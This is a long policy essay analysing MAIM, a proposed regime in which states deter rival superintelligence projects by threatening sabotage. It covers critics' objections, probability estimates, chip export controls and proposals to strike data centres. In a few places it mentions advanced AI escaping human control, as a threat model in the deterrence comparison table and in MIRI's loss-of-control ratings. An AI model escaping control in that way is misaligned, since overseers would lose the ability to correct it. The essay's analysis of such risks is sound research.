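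*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why an AI race lacks the restraint that MAD provides. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful nuclear first strike, I the cost of launching it, D the damage if the enemy strikes back, and π the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives

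V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose, using invented numbers, that I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has a 10% chance of working. Victory then has to be worth 910 to justify the attack. If D doubles to 200, victory has to be worth 1,810. Worse retaliation therefore gives each side more reason to wait. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, however, there is no retaliation, and a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. D therefore drops out of the calculation, and the severity of the catastrophe doesn't make either state more cautious.

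MAIM is meant to restore some caution by making a bid for dominance likely to fail. Suppose a bid costs I, is worth V if it succeeds, and is stopped by rivals with probability s. The bid is worthwhile only if (1 − s)V > I, or V > I/(1 − s). If sabotage works half the time, the prize has to be only twice as large as it would without sabotage. It has to be ten times as large if sabotage works 90% of the time, and a hundred times as large at 99%. So sabotage has to be close to certain before it makes a big difference, especially when the prize is world dominance. In this calculation, a state whose bid fails loses only what it spent, which is one of the critics' main complaints.

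Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM only has to hold "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for much longer, since the last century.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Governments that want to avoid a war could still start one through a misunderstanding. One might mistake a data centre that runs chatbots for a secret superintelligence project, or a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of an invasion. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that everyone knows what a given attack means and what might follow. They give an intelligence recursion as an example of something that should provoke sabotage, though rivals might struggle to recognise one in time.

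They also want governments to get better at cyberattacks, because a state that can stop a project through software has less need for missiles. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a missile strike would kill fewer people. The threat of a strike would also be more believable, since a government would hesitate less to hit an isolated building than one in a suburb.

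More surprisingly, they recommend that states agree not to harden their AI projects against sabotage. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A missile shield can be a threat because a country with a good enough one could attack first and survive the weakened retaliation. Likewise, if a government buried its data centres, its rivals might think it was preparing a bid for dominance and attack before the work was finished.

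Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so a laboratory would have to be secure enough to stop a criminal gang but not a superpower's intelligence agency. That seems possible while intelligence agencies are so much more capable than gangs, but improving security against one will often improve it against the other.

Protecting AI projects from covert sabotage and cyberattack, but not from missiles, could be more dangerous than leaving them unprotected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents deterrence as an alternative to racing, warns that AI-driven surveillance could eventually make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. The paper calls this "a dangerously unstable situation". A government that noticed a worrying project would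 have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country.

Transparency would help states work out which projects to worry about. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses besides weapons. From the outside, a data centre that answers customers' questions may look much like one that is training a dangerous model. If rivals could inspect data centres, they would be less likely to attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections.

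The obvious objection to inspections is that inspectors might steal secrets. The authors speculate that an AI system could do the inspecting instead. It would examine the code and activity on site and report only whether the project was keeping to the agreed limits. Hendrycks and Khoja said in September 2025 that work on verification looked "early yet promising". But a year later, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped did not yet exist.

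The most ambitious measure is a joint off-switch, a control that lets more than one state shut a project down. A rival with access to the switch would not need sabotage to stop the project. Both sides would have to trust that the switch worked and that nobody would use it to win a trade dispute. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, simpler forms of MAIM need no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

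### How the authors expect it to end

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to be temporary, and they don't want to rule out superintelligence permanently. They hope that ordinary AI will make countries richer while the standoff holds, and that richer countries with more to lose will get on better. States could then carry out an intelligence recursion together, slowly and under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

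Sabotage threats help bring about this ending because they make agreements enforceable. A government is unlikely to stop its own AI research just because a rival promises to do the same, but it might if it could detect cheating and disable the cheater's project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore see deterrence as a path towards cooperation, and *Against racing to AGI* predicts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

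The least developed part of the case is how threats would lead to cooperation. Deterrence can stop a state from doing something, but a joint project also requires states to agree on who runs it, how much risk is acceptable and who gets what. The Cold War is only partly encouraging, because the superpowers negotiated limits on their weapons but never built or controlled a nuclear arsenal together.

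### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and a recommendation about what they should do. Within a few sentences, TIME's article says of MAIM that "we expect it will become the default regime", and then that the United States must threaten destabilising projects for it to work. When accused of calling for attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues stress the prediction and say they are describing a dynamic that already follows from states' interests.

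The meaning of "MAIM" has shifted somewhat. In the original paper, MAIM is already the default, and the stabilising measures maintain it. In Hendrycks and Khoja's later essay, the default is "unstructured preemption", and MAIM is the more orderly arrangement that their proposals would create. The later version is clearer because it allows that states might attack each other's projects without this leading to a stable peace.

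A reader can accept either claim without the other. For example, they might expect states to sabotage each other but think that this will end in war, or doubt that governments will act in time but still want them to make the threat.

The prediction rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and the historical record is mixed. The United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme, as the authors note, but it only considered crippling China's in the 1960s and let the Soviet Union build a bomb, although it had good reason to fear both countries. The authors can reply that a superintelligence would be more dangerous than a first atomic bomb because it might remove a rival's ability to retaliate.

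The recommendation is easier to defend if the prediction is right. If states will attack each other's AI projects anyway, it is better for them to have clear warnings, remote data centres and inspections. If they would otherwise have left each other alone, encouraging them to prepare attacks and issue threats could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to control. Several of the measures, such as inspections and building away from cities, would be useful either way, but the case for expanding the means of attack depends much more on the prediction being right.

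## The view that sabotage threats will fail or backfire

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that a state might fear a rival's superintelligence, but they doubt that the threat of sabotage would make the rival stop. Some expect the threat to make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the early critics in September 2025.

### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation so likely that nobody dares to strike first. They find that four of these features are missing for AI and that the other three are uncertain.

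| Nuclear deterrence | AI | Verdict for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | No single step in AI development is obviously one step too many | Missing |
| States can see an attack coming | Developers could hide their work, and rivals could misjudge what they do see | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Missing |
| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows whether defences would survive an AI-enabled attack | Uncertain |
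| Retaliation almost always gets through | Sabotage could fail, and the victim could rebuild or train its model elsewhere | Uncertain |
| Owners seldom lose control of their weapons | An advanced AI system might escape control | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand all of this | Governments don't yet think in MAIM's terms | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, since deterrence by denial needs neither retaliation nor attribution.

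This answers two of the seven points, retaliation and attribution. Secrecy may even help MAIM, since a state that can hide its part in an attack risks less by attacking, although the victim might then blame the wrong country. The other five points still apply. One of them, the chance that the attack works, matters more for MAIM than for MAD. A country can still do unbearable damage if half of its missiles fail, but if half of all sabotage attempts fail, a state that wants to dominate the world has even odds of not being stopped.

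Wildeford and Delaney also question whether superintelligence would bring dominance. The follower might stay close behind, steal the leader's model, or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep deterring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, added that theft is a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap. That is a fair point, but a follower who can steal the leader's model also has less need to attack.

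### Drawing a red line

A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which gives its rivals an obvious moment to act. Strategists call this salami slicing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as the red line. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. AI already helps AI researchers, and he expects this help to grow smoothly, so the recursion may have no clear beginning. He also thinks the line comes too late, because rivals might have very little time to respond once thousands of automated researchers are at work.

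Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave enough time for states to respond. If the recursion were faster, they add, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

Abecassis argues that the case for threatening sabotage is circular. The threat is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry it out. He thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening things that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which comes close to blackmail. The problem is probably less severe than he suggests, because spies could supply the first evidence, but the threat would then depend on how good the spying is.

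Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire.

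In both examples, though, everyone can see that the lights have gone out or a jet has crossed a border, and only the response is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that with AI, a rival may not know that anything has happened. Vagueness about the response can deter, but it doesn't help a government that can't see the event it is meant to respond to.

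### Whether the threat is believable

The power grid example also supports the critics. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If this has deterred rivals from attacking the American grid, it may also deter them from attacking American data centres. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

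Threatening sabotage also conflicts with what governments now consider normal. Training an AI model is a legitimate business, while firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect norms to change once governments understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became normal only after everyone had seen what nuclear weapons could do, whereas MAIM would have to become normal before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

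The RAND researchers also doubt that the attacker could carry out its threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their claim that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack to stop a computing project would risk the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so few governments would believe such a threat.

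An attacker would probably need to hit hundreds of targets to end a rival's AI programme, because the rival could move its work to whatever sites were left, but it might need to hit only one to delay a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja also have methods other than missiles in mind, since they think poor security and fragile chip supplies make AI projects easy to disrupt. The RAND objection is therefore strong against a threat to stop a superpower's AI programme for good, but weaker against a threat to slow it down.

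Timing also makes the threat less credible. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could block their attack. A rival that waits for proof that a project will succeed may therefore strike too late, but if it strikes early, it may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

### Whether the damage is enough to deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a sabotage threat might fail even if it is real and the threatened state believes it, because a state that stops its own AI programme loses the programme, just as it would if a rival destroyed it.

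In an invented example, world dominance is worth 1,000 to a state, and rivals have a 95% chance of wrecking any bid for it. If the state gives up its programme, it ends with nothing. If it carries on, it probably also ends with nothing, but it has a 5% chance of winning 1,000. Giving up is therefore the worse choice unless sabotage is certain to work.

The argument is weaker if the state has to give up only part of its programme. Hendrycks and colleagues object to an intelligence recursion, and a state that avoided one could keep its data centres and the ordinary AI that runs on them. If what it kept were worth 8 of the original 10, it would lose less by giving in than by being attacked. But the 5% chance of winning 1,000 is worth 50 on average, still far more than 8. Sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time before giving in became the better choice. A cautious government might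 give in at a lower success rate, because it also fears war.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to such a figure. In his MIRI essay, he argues that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. He cites an estimate that Stuxnet damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. An AI company's chips may differ in type and belong to several operators, and engineers who notice an attack can cut the power before the attack spreads. A developer whose computing capacity doubled every six months would need about one month to recover from losing 11% of it.

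Abecassis has also seen sabotage in two tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down, but he saw no game in which sabotage stopped AI development. He admits the sample is small. The results are also evidence of what the players and organisers expected, rather than of what real attacks can do.

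If sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to deter its rivals has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis warns that this would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider less stable. The top rung of the escalation ladder already includes such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja can set aside the problems of retaliation only if states stay on the lower rungs, where the threat may be too weak to deter.

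Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if a rival keeps racing. If states reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. And if it protects its project, refuses to talk and ignores smaller attacks, everyone else learns what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state that foresaw all this would carry on no matter what.

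These benefits are real, but Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for more: that no state would dare to bid for dominance. If this reply is right, MAIM mostly slows such bids, and a state that has learned of its rival's intentions still has to decide whether to fight.

### How the threat could cause a war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM would make the world more dangerous. Nobody could be sure when a rival's project had become an emergency, so each side would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and might attack over a mistake. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards by relying on both sides being ready to strike first, when in his view peace depended on both knowing that a first strike was hopeless.

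Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would still push states towards early attacks. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM lowers the danger by adding agreed warnings and inspections.

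They are right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM. But their answer works best if states are already close to attacking each other, and Mazarr doesn't think states are that close. He reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. If so, a government that started threatening data centres could create fear that had barely existed before. Some American statements from September 2026 suggest that this calm may not last, including Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

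*Against racing to AGI* warns that better security could leave rivals with missiles as their only threat. A well-funded project might soon use many AI systems to find and repair flaws in its own software, which would make it hard to hack. The paper adds that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wartime. The situation could become unstable if just one rival lost its milder options than missiles, even if other states kept theirs.

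If cyberattacks fail and conventional missiles can't reach enough of the hundreds of targets RAND describes, MAIM's only threat that could stop a project for good is a nuclear one. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement not to harden projects, but companies would still have to fix their software to keep criminals out.

*Against racing to AGI* doesn't reject deterrence, however. It says that a race without deterrence could also end in nuclear war, and leaves open which is riskier. But it predicts that any deterrence would be temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving and developers would eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a large data centre that anyone could attack.

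### A one-in-four estimate

Delaney has tried to put a number on MAIM as a prediction. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the saboteur, and he breaks the prediction into three claims:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China takes hostile action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
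3. If that happens too, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

He puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months at about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252).

Delaney gives reasons on both sides of each claim. China watches American AI closely, but influential people there are more sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese warhead. If China did expect to lose its power, American promises would do little to reassure it, because an unbeatable country can break its promises. Still, China might fear retaliation, or hope to keep up by copying. Delaney thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But backing down could make the United States look weak, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to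 little.

Delaney's 25% doesn't quite match its description. He counts the claim about Chinese action as true only if the action delays American AI by six months, so on his own figures the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whatever the United States does next. The 25% is the chance that China causes this delay and the United States also backs down, which is closer to what MAIM predicts. Neither figure clearly covers the case where the United States holds back in advance, so China never has to attack, although that would be MAIM's greatest success.

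Delaney treats the three claims as "largely independent". They don't have to be independent for him to multiply their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. But the result is wrong if he would have given the same 60% for the United States backing down whether or not China had attacked. He says that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. An attack would therefore suggest that China thought the United States was likely to back down.

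Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down, and China can partly tell whether it would. China attacks with 80% probability if the United States would back down and with 30% probability if it would fight. The overall chance of an attack is still 60% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6), but the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down rises from 36% to 48%. Multiplying this by the 70% chance that China is afraid gives 34%.

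China might also be more likely to attack when the United States would not back down. Delaney mentions that China might find it easier to attack American data centres if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, but the United States might be less willing to back down during a war. If China attacks with 50% probability when the United States would back down and 75% when it would fight, the overall chance of an attack is again 60%, but the final result falls to 21%. The same three figures could give anything from 14% to 42%, depending on how the chance of an attack is connected to American willingness to back down.

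The next table goes back to simple multiplication and changes the figures themselves.

| China expects to lose its power | China delays American AI | The United States backs down | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 35% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 70% | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| 70% | 60% | 100% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |

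Halving any one figure halves the result, and complete certainty about one claim still leaves it below 50%, so anyone who expects MAIM to work has to be fairly confident of all three. A reader who accepts RAND's doubts about what an attacker could do would lower the middle figure. These probabilities are one researcher's judgment, and they are more useful for showing how the disagreements relate to each other than for estimating how likely MAIM is to work. Still, even a one-in-four chance would be enough reason for governments to prepare for it.

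### What the critics would do instead

Several critics propose making countries less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to "ride out" the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it down. Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also have the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind.

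This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic. The RAND researchers draw on the Cold War, when protected weapons helped to keep the peace. But a nuclear submarine protects a country's ability to retaliate, while a hardened data centre protects the project that the rival fears. Resilience would calm a rival only if the rival also believed that it could cope with whatever the project produced.

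Mazarr thinks a country could ride out its rival's success, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. No single step would give one country complete superiority. But if growth became strongly superexponential, a country that had planned to do this might find that it couldn't. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends a great deal on how suddenly AI improves.

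Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher option, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its projects and hides their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible.

MIRI's researchers think a race is too dangerous even if nobody attacks anyone, because the winner might lose control of its AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four possible futures. In one, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and then agree to a halt. The others are a regime of sabotage threats, an American government project that races for control, and light regulation much like today's.

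| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| American government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The researchers who gave the ratings already favour a halt, and they were rating one that works. The paper acknowledges that a halt would be hard to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI. It is most useful for explaining what separates sabotage threats from an agreement. Both depend on breakout time, the time a country would need to move secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI, because rivals have to notice and respond before it runs out. Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty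 of 1922. If they also let each other monitor their projects, a regime of threats would gradually turn into something close to an agreed halt.

Without such measures, the paper suggests, threats may become less effective over time. Each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair, so a saboteur could eventually run out of methods. Even a stable standoff might not prevent an accident, because a country that had given up on dominating others could still build an AI that it couldn't control, simply to make money.

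MIRI's researchers and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a lasting solution needs inspections and enforcement, but they differ over how early the restrictions should begin. Abecassis would draw the red line at the production of advanced chips, or at gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Factories and large data centres are much easier to see than a change in how a company uses its software, so this red line would address many of his objections to MAIM. But governments would have to give up some of the ordinary AI that Hendrycks and colleagues hope will make them richer and easier to get along with.

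## The view that the leader should act first to keep its lead

Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop any country from dominating the world through AI, and many of their critics want countries to be able to live with a rival's success. Others would rather keep the United States so far ahead that it needs neither plan, but they disagree about how far it should go to stay there. The mildest proposals withhold chips and models from China, a more ambitious one adds a crash programme to build AGI first, and the most extreme involves preparing to attack Chinese data centres.

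### Withholding chips and models

Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (2026) argues for withholding technology from China. Anthropic thinks that if Washington acts soon, the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It imagines two versions of that year. In the first, American officials have stopped chip smuggling, closed China's access to chips in other countries and made distillation much harder, so China gets the equivalent of America's 2028 models only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, they have done little, and China trails by only a few months. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and army and by selling cheap systems abroad.

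One of Anthropic's reasons is that AI could replace the many people authoritarian governments have always needed to watch and punish everyone else. Another is that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead allows more caution, because companies with a rival close behind release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate them.

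Competition among American laboratories weakens the argument about caution. The leading ones are only a few months apart, so each would still have to worry about the others even with a two-year lead over China. Anthropic would also profit from rules that hold back its competitors, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong.

The lower end of its target, a 12-month lead, seems achievable. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead in mid-2026 and keeps its present pace. For the lead to reach 12 months by mid-2028, Chinese developers would have to make 19 months' worth of progress in 24 months, or about 80% of the American pace. A 12-month lead also fits the Institute for Progress's estimate that America's advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. For a 24-month lead, Chinese developers could make only seven months' worth of progress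 in those two years. That would require far more effective controls than today's, or a burst of American progress that China couldn't match.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of both the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Without the restriction on machines, China could more easily replace the chips it can't buy. Its chipmakers lack the extreme-ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits, and Anthropic reports that they can't yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, treats the controls as half of a strategy that also includes building more computing capacity in the United States and allied countries. A lead in chips can also lead to better algorithms, because developers need computing power to test new ones. If it does, the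 controls slow China's progress in AI, and the effect compounds over time.

Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories also say a shortage of chips is one of the main limits on their progress. But Huawei would probably trail Nvidia even without the controls, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the gap they caused. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, but their models are only about seven months ahead. The controls have therefore probably limited China's supply of chips more than the quality of its models.

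Anthropic blames evasion for much of this. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. When Anthropic wrote in May 2026, the law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. The House of Representatives had voted 369–22 in January to close this gap, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill. Washington tightened its rules on leasing in November. Anthropic expects a shortage of chips to hinder distillation too, because a company needs computing power to train a model on the answers it has copied.

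The US has also relaxed the controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than China could legally buy before, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own.

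China can withhold supplies too. It dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many electronic products. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. A country that relies on denying supplies to its rivals needs secure supplies of its own, and the United States doesn't yet have them.

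In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, technology analyst Paul Triolo criticises the purpose of the controls as well as their results. He traces them to a concern in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI, which later became a concern that China in particular might use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages". Anthropic's example of a model that finds software flaws partly answers this complaint, because it describes a specific advantage. That advantage is temporary, though, since defenders can use similar models to repair the flaws. A case for a lasting lead needs a bigger advantage, and supporters of a crash programme think superintelligence would provide one.

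### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). People in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised it in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Aschenbrenner argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. If he is right, coming second would be intolerable, and it could make sense to spend almost anything to come first.

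Katzke and Futerman distinguish this view from the one more common in Washington, at least when they wrote, that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China. Anthropic's position is closer to the latter. It warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. China could tolerate a general American advantage, as it has for decades, but it might not expect to survive a successful American sprint to superintelligence.

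A national project would also be hard to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and executives from leading laboratories. It found that setting up and securing such a project "wouldn't be easy". Katzke and Futerman point out that strict security might put off talented researchers. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, which would make spying harder but make the project easier to destroy in one attack.

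In testimony to Congress, Mark Beall (2025) said the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to narrow talks with China on superintelligence, and perhaps a deal if both sides could verify it. A strong US AI programme might persuade China to negotiate. But China would have to believe that the United States would give up superintelligence, which is harder to believe after the United States has spent a fortune pursuing it.

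### Preparing for an attack

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers what the United States should do if it might lose. Its author is Jacob Stokes, the former Obama official whose discussion of strikes on Chinese data centres made headlines in September. He doesn't try to predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists and examines the choices that governments would face in four phases:

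1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is about to reach it.
3. One country has it and the other doesn't.
4. Both countries have it.

An attack to prevent AGI is most tempting in the second phase. Before that, the attacker can't be sure the rival will succeed, and afterwards the rival may be able to use AGI to defend itself. But Stokes warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart, because AGI may arrive gradually or out of sight.

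Stokes recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. At an online event, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should examine possible ways of disrupting Chinese efforts, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He said they should start by working out what intelligence would justify acting.

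The report describes several ways a lagging country could disrupt the leader's AGI, from infiltration and cyberattack to bombing. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, his reason is that states already treat hacking, to some extent, as normal behaviour short of war. He calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option and says they would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed.

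Headlines about bombing made the proposal sound more aggressive than it is. CNAS lists the exercise among nine recommendations, one of which is to open diplomatic channels on AI with China. Stokes, unlike Aschenbrenner, doesn't think AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and he thinks that might sometimes be unworkable. This weakens the case for bombing, because a government would be risking nuclear war to prevent an advantage its rival might never gain.

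Also, as Wilkins points out, the United States is the "laggard state" in Stokes's scenario. The United States is ahead now and has much less reason to attack, especially if growth is superexponential, because its advantage would then increase while it waits. An attack makes sense for a leader mainly if it expects a rival to overtake it, for instance after what Stokes calls a "surprise technological breakthrough".

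The result of an exercise may depend largely on what the players already believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Players who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. An exercise therefore can't settle whether an attack would be wise, but it could still help officials who might otherwise have to consider the question for the first time and answer it in a few days, without the usual checks. Stokes likewise defends his proposal as a way to think through the particulars early. A CNAS commentary (2025) from the previous December had urged more humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

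Planning may also alarm the country it is aimed at. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that one of CNAS's founders later became a White House official and suggested that such ideas could become policy. Global Times has its own reasons to sound outraged, but Chinese intelligence analysts might reasonably draw the same conclusion. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres for self-preservation. It is hard to explain why fear of a rival's AGI would justify an attack by one country but not by the other.

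### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman use this symmetry to argue against sprinting. For the sake of argument, they accept the beliefs of those who support a sprint: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. China and Russia would then have the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on, and might attack an American project before it was finished. They could do this without starting a full nuclear war, and might bet that the United States would respond with restraint to a cyberattack or to conventional strikes on its data centres and chip factories.

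The United States could escape this danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. In that case they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It might hide the project. But it would need huge amounts of electricity and equipment and many well-known researchers, all of which rivals can monitor.
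- Its rivals might think they could win. That requires a very close race, which leaves no spare time for safety.

Theft presents the United States with another dilemma. It loses the lead it was racing for if its rivals can steal the model, but guarding the model well enough to stop them gives them more reason to attack.

The weakest part of the argument is the first escape. A government might sprint because its rivals are unaware for now, hoping to finish before they notice. It would have to keep its spending low enough not to alert them, which seems almost impossible for anything resembling the Manhattan Project. A private company that already runs large data centres might manage it more easily, since its work would look like ordinary business.

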